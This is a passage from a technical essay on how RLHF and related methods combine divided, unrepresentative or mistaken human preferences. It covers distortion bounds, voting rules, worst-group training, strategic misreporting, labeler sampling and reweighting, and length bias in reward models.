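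Labels carry a little information about how strongly people feel if people choose less consistently when they have less at stake. Suppose each student chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, with the benefits as scores. Students who would lose 1 unit choose silence only 73% of the time, while those who would gain 10 almost always choose to hear about the grant. The share of labels in favor of mentioning it rises from 20% to 41.5%, or to 40.6% if the gain is only 3. The right answer is different in the two cases, but the shares differ by less than one percentage point.

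### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a method can serve a population with divided preferences. They divide the average utility of the best possible policy by that of the policy the method produces, and call the largest value of this ratio across populations the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the achievable average utility.

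In their model, each person's utility $u$ for a response lies between 0 and 1, and the person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The number $s$ (their $\beta$) measures how sharply choices respond to utility. At $s=4.6$, a person choosing between responses with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

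$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is 2.34 at $s=4.6$. To see why, suppose 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The special response wins half its comparisons, because a small group that strongly prefers it balances a large group that slightly prefers the alternatives. All the other pairs are also split evenly, so the labels give no hint about which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of about 2.34.

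Gölz and colleagues favor Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024. This method estimates how often each response beats each other response, rather than scoring responses individually, then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. For the earlier labeler with cyclic preferences, that policy would produce each of the three responses a third of the time.

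| Method | Distortion at $s=4.6$, policy free to change | Distortion when the policy must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with $s$, and has no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| DPO | Same as RLHF | Same as RLHF |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |

The value of 2.34 comes from the logistic curve, which is steepest where two utilities are equal and flattens as the gap between them grows. Labels therefore understate strong preferences compared with weak ones. At $s=4.6$, the slope at the center is 2.34 times the average slope up to the largest possible gap. Nash learning compares its policy directly with the best one, so this factor enters its guarantee once. RLHF compares responses through their results against other responses, so the factor enters twice, giving $2.34^2$, or about 5.5.

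RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. Suppose 96% of people value response $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0, while the other 4% value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Nearly all the labels compare $a$ or $b$ with $c$. Again at $s=4.6$, $b$ wins 4.9% of its comparisons with $c$ and $a$ wins 4.6%, so $b$ gets a slightly higher score than $a$. The starting policy almost never produces $c$, and the limit on changes keeps $c$ rare. Training therefore shifts the policy toward $b$ rather than $a$, even though $b$ has an average utility of 0.04 and $a$ has 0.21. If labelers had compared $a$ with $b$ directly, they would have preferred $a$ about 70% of the time.

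This example depends on labelers mostly judging a response that the policy hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know how large RLHF's distortion is when the compared responses come from the starting policy itself, which is closer to how many developers collect data. Their analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out anything a reward model learns from similar prompts. Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so it gives little information about typical populations. The reference list of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) includes a follow-up that Haghtalab wrote with Oko, Ulichney and Bao. Its title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which suggests a less severe conclusion.

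### Other ways to combine preferences

A developer who doesn't want a Borda count can first train a model to predict the share of labels that each response would win against every other response, then apply a different voting rule to the predictions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, only the Borda count can be calculated from these shares, so the developer can't use a rule that counts first choices. They also show that the developer can use the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

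In the crash example, Copeland puts A first because A wins both of its majority votes. Nash learning would also choose A if the policy were free to change. Neither method helps in the grant example, because the majority prefers silence.

A further problem is that real reward models can't give every response whatever score fits best. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models that compute the score as a weighted sum of a response's features, as a reward model's last layer does with features from the rest of the network. They prove that such a model, fitted with Bradley-Terry, can score $b$ above $a$ even when every person prefers $a$. An unrestricted Borda count never scores $b$ above $a$ in that case.

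A reward model can score a response below one that every labeler likes less. Suppose responses differ only in detail and warmth. Sixty percent of labelers like both but care three times as much about detail. The other 40% dislike both, and dislike warmth three times as much as detail. Response $a$ has one more unit of detail than $b$ and two fewer units of warmth. The first group prefers $a$, because $3\times1-1\times2=1$, and so does the second, because $-1\times1+3\times2=5$. But suppose most comparisons in the dataset vary only one feature, by one unit. Labelers then choose the more detailed response 60% of the time when detail varies, and the warmer response 60% of the time when warmth varies. The model therefore gives both features a weight of about 0.41 and scores $a$ 0.41 below $b$.

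This example relies on an uneven mix of comparisons, but Ge and colleagues prove that the failure can occur even when people compare every pair equally often. Their alternative combines the Copeland rule with a guarantee that a response ranks above another if everyone prefers it. It also reproduces the majority's ranking when that ranking is consistent and the features can express it. The proofs don't show how often ordinary reward models break these conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a trainable method that breaks them less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real preferences.

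### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can try to help whichever group the policy serves worst, instead of maximizing average benefit. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts labelers into groups and fits a separate reward model to each group, using expectation-maximization, as RE-PO does. Each labeler joins the group whose model best predicts their labels, then each model trains again on its group's labels, and the two steps repeat. Policy training then always targets the group with the lowest expected score.

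To sort labelers into types, the developer needs several labels from each person and a record of who gave each one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify types of labeler and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Several linked comparisons by one person can amount to such a ranking.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the approach with simulated labelers, using GPT-4 to make choices according to assigned preferences. They first trained single reward models on different mixes of choices from two groups.

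| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority's choices | Accuracy on the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The single reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance once the majority was twice as large. Most of the drop in accuracy came between ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, so even a minority of one third can lose its influence.

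The researchers then trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often each group's simulated members preferred them to that starting model. The policy trained with a single reward model on a 10:1 mix had win rates of 55.1% with the majority and 45.1% with the minority, compared with 57.5% and 60.0% for MaxMin-RLHF. But the researchers describe the users in their clustering experiment as evenly split, so a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix may be a fairer comparison. Its win rates were 56.0% and 52.0%, which reduces MaxMin-RLHF's advantage with the minority from 15 points to 8. The test used only 50 prompts, so it is uncertain whether the 8-point difference even favors MaxMin-RLHF.

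The rule itself is also flawed because it compares scores from different reward models, and preference comparisons don't set a zero point for any of them. In the grant example, if silence scores 0 for both groups, mentioning the grant scores $-1$ for high-income students and $+10$ for low-income students. The lowest score is $-1$ with the grant and 0 without it, so the rule chooses silence. If the developer instead shifts each group's scores so that its two responses average zero, mentioning the grant scores $-0.5$ and $+5$, while silence scores $+0.5$ and $-5$. The best policy under the rule then mentions the grant half the time. The preferences haven't changed, so the developer's choice of zero point determines how well the rule protects low-income students.

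### Incentives to misreport

All of these methods assume that labelers report what they actually prefer. Under a Borda count, labelers can sometimes get a result they like better by lying. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, A, C. A's Borda score is 1.6 and B's is 1.4, so A wins. If the 40% falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's score falls to 1.2 and B wins. The false labels would look like sincere disagreement, and repeating the comparisons wouldn't expose the lie if the labelers stuck to it.

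A rule that removes the incentive to misreport preferences can serve labelers poorly overall. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a method strategyproof if no labeler can ever get a policy they prefer by misreporting. It proves that with $k$ labelers, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit, which is 5% with 20 labelers. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can leave most voters with a very bad outcome.

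MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof either. Another existing method maximizes average benefit, and Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest labeler destroys nearly all of that benefit. The labeler disagrees with everyone else about what matters and claims to care a lot about a feature that affects nobody.

One compromise is to estimate each labeler's feature weights separately and take the median for each feature. If five labelers have length weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. If the fifth labeler exaggerates and their weight rises to 500, the mean jumps from 3 to 102, but the median stays at 3. Labelers therefore gain less by lying, though they can still gain something. The resulting policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labelers and labels grow. The method needs enough varied labels from each person to estimate their weights, and its guarantee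 assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently.

These results concern what labelers could do and aren't evidence that they do it. Paid labelers usually don't know how others will vote, and many may not care how the finished system behaves. The risk seems greater when a company trains a model on feedback from its own users, who have a stake in the result.

### Giving each response a range of scores

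A developer may also want to know where hidden context matters, whichever rule combines the preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and Zhang and colleagues later adapted it to predict disagreement. The other, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, training maximizes the probability that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than a score drawn for the other.

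The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where some labelers had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In the original data, the reward model could distinguish the two tasks by their prompts, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behavior. To hide the task, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labelers 63% of the time when it used the same standard as they did.

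They then collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. They counted how often each reward model gave the harmful response a higher score. For the distributional models, they also computed a cautious score, using the 1st percentile of a response's range of scores instead of the mean. This gives a low score to a response that most labelers would like but some would strongly reject.

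| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
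| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ordinary model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases (47 pairs), against 13.4% (25 pairs) for the cautious categorical model. The cautious model's helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. Without the cautious score, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so the improvement came from how the researchers used the ranges.

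These figures measure which of two existing responses the reward model scores higher. The researchers didn't train a policy on any of these models, so the experiment doesn't show how often a chatbot would produce harmful responses. Relabeling also made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original dataset, where the prompt usually revealed the task. The 25.1% figure may therefore overstate the harm of mixing the two kinds of label in practice.

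The ranges can also help detect hidden context in a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate what share of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's range. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, the share was 89% with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both. A developer who saw such a drop after merging two datasets would have reason to suspect that their labelers had applied different standards. The categorical version gave 63%, 53% and 41% for the same data, so shares should only be compared within one version.

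Cautious scoring suits cases where some people strongly object to a response, but it doesn't help people who miss out on a benefit. If a model had learned the true benefits in the grant example, the cautious score would be $-1$ for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so the chatbot still wouldn't mention it.

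## Whose feedback is collected

Every method of combining preferences is limited to the preferences of the people who supplied the labels. A sample of labelers is representative of a population if their judgments are distributed in the same proportions as the whole population's would be. The developer therefore has to specify the population. It could be the system's users, the adult citizens of a country (many of whom may never use the product), or everyone the system affects, including a person whom a user wants help harassing. For technical questions, it might be experts.

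These populations can reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a user asks for help with something risky, and labelers choose between a refusal and an answer. One group prefers the refusal 90% of the time, and another prefers it 40% of the time. In an equal mix of the two groups, 65% of labels favor refusing, and the fitted score gap is 0.62 in favor of the refusal. If only 10% of the labelers come from the first group, the share falls to $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.4=0.45$, and the gap becomes 0.20 in favor of the answer. The answer scores higher whenever the first group makes up less than a fifth of the sample.

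The 45% figure is wrong only if the target was the equal mix. If the first group makes up half of a country's adults but a tenth of the chatbot's users, 65% is the right figure for the country's adults and 45% for the users. Which of the two populations to target can't be decided statistically.

### What reweighting can and can't fix

A developer who has chosen a target population can correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting each label by the labeller's group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here the weights are $0.5/0.1=5$ for the first group and $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for the second. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight brings the share preferring refusal back to 65%.

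The correction costs precision, because a few labels now carry much of the total. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{100\times5^2+900\times0.56^2}\approx360$$

The 1,000 labels are about as informative as 360 from people drawn at random from the target population. The formula is exact when both groups are evenly split. On this pair, the first group is nearly unanimous, so its share is easier to estimate and the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 780.

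Giving a group's labels more weight also gives each person in that group more influence. If five people supplied all 100 of the first group's labels, the weights raise each person's share of the total influence from 2% to 10%. This could easily happen in a dataset like Anthropic's, where about 20 workers produced most of the comparisons.

Reweighting the feedback cannot represent a group that is missing from the sample, because none of its feedback was collected. The developer can only use another group's feedback instead and hope that the two groups judge alike.

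Differences within a group cause a less visible problem. Suppose all of the first group's labelers come from the fifth of the group that does online crowdwork. These crowdworkers prefer the refusal 90% of the time, but the rest of the group prefers it only 50% of the time. The true rate is then 58% for the group and 49% for the population, so a narrow majority of the population wants the answer, but the weighted sample still gives 65% for the refusal. Weighting by more characteristics helps only if they correlate with the difference, and each one divides the sample into smaller cells.

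Even a perfectly representative sample does not settle which voting rule to use. On a representative panel of students, the other students would still have outvoted the low-income students who needed to hear about the grant.

### Who has supplied the feedback

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. They screened applicants partly on how closely their judgments of sensitive text matched the researchers'. That screening makes labels more consistent, but it also favors people who share the researchers' sense of what is offensive.

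*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* describes an effort to widen participation. The researchers recruited English-speaking workers on the survey platform Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Two samples, one British and one American, roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For other countries, the researchers ran 33 studies and set quotas so that no region dominated. Participants rated responses without guidelines about what makes a response good. They were born in 75 countries, but the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

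The researchers used PRISM to simulate letting a small group choose a language model for everyone. They drew people at random, found the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how well other participants liked it. Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the whole American sample than representative groups of 100 did.

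Groups of 100 white Americans, however, appeared to choose slightly better models for the whole sample than representative groups did, while non-white participants ended up worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. The groups chose among 21 finished models and no reward model was trained, but the same thing could happen with an average reward.

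No single model pleased most people. The most popular one in the American sample came first in 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, usually against three others. Some of the variation also came from what people chose to talk about. Participants outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. When a developer collects feedback on users' own prompts, the data therefore reflects the topics those users choose as well as their opinions.

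Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) note in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that public preference datasets seldom record labelers' backgrounds in as much detail as PRISM. Without those records, nobody can calculate weights or find out which groups are missing.

### Whether background changes safety judgments

An unrepresentative sample of raters does no harm if everyone would have given the same labels. To check this, researchers need several people's ratings of the same material, along with the raters' backgrounds. *DICES dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides such ratings for the safety of chatbot conversations and treats disagreement between raters as information.

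Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on different groups' judgments. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. One asked why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the response accepted the premise and blamed their upbringing. A small model without safety training wrote the responses, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

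The researchers estimated how each characteristic was related to the ratings while holding the others fixed. They describe men as rating responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women agree that a response is toxic, 18% lower odds means about 45% of men agree. The table shows the other differences converted the same way.

| Group, and whom it is compared with | Quality | Change in odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing, if half the comparison group agrees |
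|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men, women | Stereotyped | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants, White participants | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
| Black participants, White participants | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Ages 51 to 60, ages 18 to 30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

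These seven differences are unlikely to be flukes, because chance alone should have produced fewer than one result this significant among the 70 coefficients estimated. But most of the gaps are modest, and the other 63 coefficients showed no clear effect. Of gender, politics, ethnicity, age and country, only gender had a clear effect on toxicity, the quality closest to safety.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and among men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A developer who added more women to a panel would shift the average rating a little, but couldn't predict any one woman's rating with much confidence.

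### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points. None of these choices had a detectable effect on the other quality.

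The differences went the same way across the seven models, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because all seven learned from the same ratings. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, so different groups rated different sets of responses. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so they rated fewer than half of the responses in the pool. Some of the effect may therefore come from which responses each group saw, and testing more models trained on the same ratings can't rule this out.

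It is also unclear whose standard the scores reflect. Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. GPT-4o-mini's scores may simply reflect the liberal or White participants' idea of emotional awareness. The researchers checked its scores against the judgments of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but they didn't ask the groups themselves. Black participants might well prefer the model trained on their own ratings.

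Each response had about three raters, and the researchers compared five ways of preparing their toxicity ratings for training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

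Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that what looks like noise between raters "may be an essential safety signal". But the training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings to train on, while majority voting gave 1,761, one per response. Raters fully agreed on only about 15% of responses, so requiring full agreement left roughly 260.

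The comparison with averaging is more informative because averaging, like voting, leaves one label per response and erases the disagreement, yet it achieved 95% of the reduction. Voting probably barely beat using a single rater because three people choosing among five options often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The result is a good reason to average graded ratings when there are only a few per response, but it is much weaker evidence that a model learns something from seeing the disagreement itself.

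Other technical choices had effects of a similar size. A five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no scale, but the researchers created the yes-or-no scale by discarding neutral ratings, which again left less data. When they trained for both qualities at once, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020. The difference of 0.139 is about four times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

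The results show that changing the group of raters can measurably change a model's behavior. But they come from small models without safety training, on prompts about a single subject, so they aren't evidence of how much a rater's background would matter in a large commercial system.

### Whose opinions reward models match

Most developers don't choose labelers by group, so another approach is to check whose opinions finished reward models resemble. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) did this for seven open reward models, using PRISM and a set of American opinion surveys called OpinionQA.

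The reward model scores every possible answer to a survey question. Yang converts the scores to shares that add up to one, so an answer's share is $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the answers. These shares are then compared with the shares of a group's members who chose each answer:

$$\text{match}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\text{distance between the two sets of shares on } q}{\text{largest possible distance}}\right)$$

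Here $Q$ is the set of questions. A match of 1 means the shares are identical on every question, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

The match with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. In Yang's tests, the match depended more on the reward model than on the group it was compared with. However, the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was mostly similar across models. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

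The absolute figures are hard to interpret because they depend on the size of the score gaps. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question. A reward model that scores "yes" 0.1 above "no" gives "yes" a share of 52%, for a match of about 0.92. A model that scores "yes" 3 points higher gives it a share of 95%, for a match of 0.65. Both models favor the majority's answer, but the one that barely separates the two answers appears much better aligned. For the same reason, a model with small score gaps will tend to match groups whose members are evenly divided. This could explain part of the agreement about which groups rank highest, though Yang doesn't test it.

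The results also can't be traced back to the labelers. One of the seven reward models, UltraRM, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. A reward model also starts as a language model with its own biases, and comparing the reward model with that starting model would show how much the feedback added.

Yang also tested for stereotypes. These tests count only the top-scoring answer, so they don't depend on the conversion to shares. One test includes a question about who planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The Beaver model never scored this kind of answer highest anywhere in the test, while Pythia 1B tended to favor it. On a second test, UltraRM favored the stereotyped sentence for every demographic group.

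Prompting a reward model to adopt a particular group's views made little difference. Yang tried three ways of putting a description of the group before each question, and most models matched the group better without the description. A developer who wanted any of these seven models to reflect another group's preferences would have had to change the training data. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models might respond differently.

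### Choosing labelers by lottery

Citizens' assemblies also attract unrepresentative volunteers, and many solve this by sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas. Sana and colleagues apply sortition to preference data in a method called Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO). DemPO selects a panel from a pool of raters, considering only panels that meet every quota. It sets the lottery's odds to maximize the lowest chance any rater has of being chosen, then the next lowest, and so on.

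Suppose 1,000 people in the refusal example supplied one label each, and a panel of 100 needs 50 people from each group. Each person in the first group then has a 50% chance of selection, and each person in the second has a 5.6% chance. This nine-to-one ratio is the same as the ratio between the weights of 5 and 0.56, so sortition with a single characteristic is equivalent to ordinary reweighting. Sortition becomes useful when a panel must meet many quotas at once. But each quota covers only one characteristic, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of people over 60 without including any women over 60.

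DemPO can use the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" version draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons, with equal weight for each member. The "soft panel" version keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance of selection $\pi_i$:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Here $k$ is the panel size and $L_i$ is the average loss on person $i$'s comparisons. This equals the hard version's average loss over many draws.

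Sana and colleagues applied both versions to PRISM, with quotas that matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 people. They trained Llama models with DPO and tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers.

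| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | People | Comparisons | Win rate against training on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | – |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The hard panel also beat PRISM's own representative American sample, with a win rate of 57.6%. The ranking was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with model size.

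Representativeness probably explains little of the hard panel's success. The hard and soft panels have the same loss on average, so they should have done about equally well if the mix of people were what mattered. The soft panel's advantage over unweighted training was only two points, and some of that may come from giving each person equal weight regardless of how many comparisons they supplied.

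The hard-panel model also trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times, while the model trained on everyone's comparisons went through them twice, because every model trained for the same number of steps. Sana and colleagues shortened the hard-panel model's training until its parameters had changed about as much as the other models' had, which still took about 12 passes over the data, and it still ranked first. They didn't include the obvious control, a panel of 145 people drawn without quotas. They also drew only one panel, and their margins of error don't account for how much results would vary between panels.

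The panel was also not very American, with only 56 of its 145 members coming from PRISM's American study. Another 27 were in the British study, and the rest came from elsewhere, because the researchers drew from PRISM's whole pool of raters to make the quotas easier to meet. A Briton of the right age, religion and education counted toward the American quotas, which is another example of the within-group problem. The soft panel's small gain is the better estimate of how much demographic balance helped here.

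### Experts and the public

Some people will object that a representative sample is the wrong goal for many safety questions. Whether a set of instructions would help someone make a toxin is a question of chemistry, and a perfectly representative panel would know no more chemistry than the public does. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* raises a related worry about what people prefer for themselves. For example, participants may like a chatbot that acts human without knowing of the evidence that this can be harmful.

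Ali and colleagues reply that technical expertise should "serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it". They also say their results show that inclusive methods make models safer. But their experiments compared groups of the public only with one another, not with experts, so the results can't settle this dispute.

The stronger reply is that most decisions about refusing combine a factual question with a question of values. In the refusal example, the first group might prefer the refusal because they overestimate the danger. If they heard from a chemist and their support fell from 90% to 50%, support in the equal mix would fall from 65% to 45%, and the majority would no longer prefer the refusal, even though everyone's vote still counted the same. If their support stayed at 90%, that would suggest they are less willing to accept the risk, and a chemist has no special authority over how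 much risk other people should accept.

This division of labor doesn't always work. Developers can't explain to a panel of the public why a laboratory protocol is dangerous without spreading the dangerous details. In such cases the public could still set the general policy, such as how much legitimate research the system may obstruct to make misuse harder, and experts cleared to see the details could apply it to individual responses. The experts' labels should take priority for those responses.

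It is less obvious who the experts are on insults and harassment. The people a remark targets may recognize its meaning when others miss it, and PRISM suggests that a person's position in society can affect their authority to define harm. A representative sample doesn't give the people targeted any extra say. If a slur targets 2% of the population, a representative panel of 145 would include about three of them. A developer who wants to rely on their knowledge has to deliberately recruit more of them and decide openly how much their labels should count.

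## Errors that most labelers share

A panel can match the population on every characteristic and still be wrong, because people tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose one response states a wrong answer confidently, another gives the right answer with some hedging, and 60% of people prefer the wrong one. A single labeler then gets the pair wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 labelers 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 labelers 98% of the time.

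Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into variance, which is how much the estimate changes from sample to sample, and bias, which is how far it is from the truth on average. Suppose only 10% of people would still choose the wrong answer after checking it. The share recorded from $n$ labels then has a mean squared error of

$$(0.6-0.1)^2+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{n}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The total is 0.49 with one label and about 0.25 with 101, so the extra labels remove nearly all the variance and none of the bias. Random flips also bias the recorded share, but only toward 50%, so the majority stays right unless a shared error pushes the share past 50%.

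Some theory behind reward models doesn't allow for errors that most labelers share. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats each label as an unbiased draw from the population's preference and makes that preference the learning target. By this definition, if 60% of labelers prefer a response, that majority can't be mistaken. To call its choice an error, a developer needs a standard from outside the labels, such as a verified answer.

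### Why trusting the majority backfires

Most corrections for random error assume that the majority is right, so they strengthen an error that most labelers share. Suppose 60% of labels favor the wrong answer and a developer assumes a 30% flip rate. The backwards formula raises that 60% to 75%, and the wrong answer's lead in score grows from 0.41 to 1.10. Discarding labels that contradict a confident model also fails when the model has learned the shared error, because the discarded labels are the correct ones.

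Estimating each labeler's reliability can do more harm. In the earlier example, RE-PO came to treat the labels of a consistent minority as consistently reversed. It would do the same to labelers who kept choosing correctly while most others kept choosing wrongly.

The underlying problem is a symmetry. In one common model, described in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), labeler $k$ reports the preference implied by the scores with probability $q_k$:

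$$P_k(i\succ j)=q_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i)$$

Reversing the sign of every score and replacing every $q_k$ with $1-q_k$ leaves these probabilities unchanged. The labels therefore fit equally well whether most labelers are usually right or usually wrong, so a method has to assume which is true. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that its method works because most comparisons are reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates in more detail how often each labeler confuses one verdict with another, but it infers the true preferences from the same labels. A set of pairs with verified answers would provide a better basis for deciding whether most labelers are right.

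Simulated control tasks provide some evidence that the assumption matters. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* made labeling errors depend on features of the behavior being judged. In some of these settings, a leading noise-robust method learned much less well.

### Length

Labelers often choose the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies that found this tendency across several ways of collecting preferences, and others that found length to be a dominant style factor in crowdsourced voting. However, Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, whether people or GPT-3.5 did the labeling. They capped responses at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so lengths could vary less than in ordinary chat.

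Labelers often prefer longer answers as a matter of taste. The preference becomes a shared error when they assume a longer answer is better without checking its quality, but the labels look the same in either case.

Recent reward models still tend to give longer responses higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score for an 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers tried to remove the effect with a probe, a small model that reads a signal from a larger model's internal activations, but the correlation rose to 0.44. In two other tests, the correlation started at 0.27 and 0.30, and the correction made no significant difference. Longer responses may be better on average, so these correlations are an upper limit on the bias.

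Reward models can also exaggerate people's weak preferences. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test for this that uses votes in which people rejected a response that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that picks the longer response departs from its human labels. But the test treats the human vote as correct, so it can't detect a mistake that people and the reward model share. Other surface features are involved too, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures the effects of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

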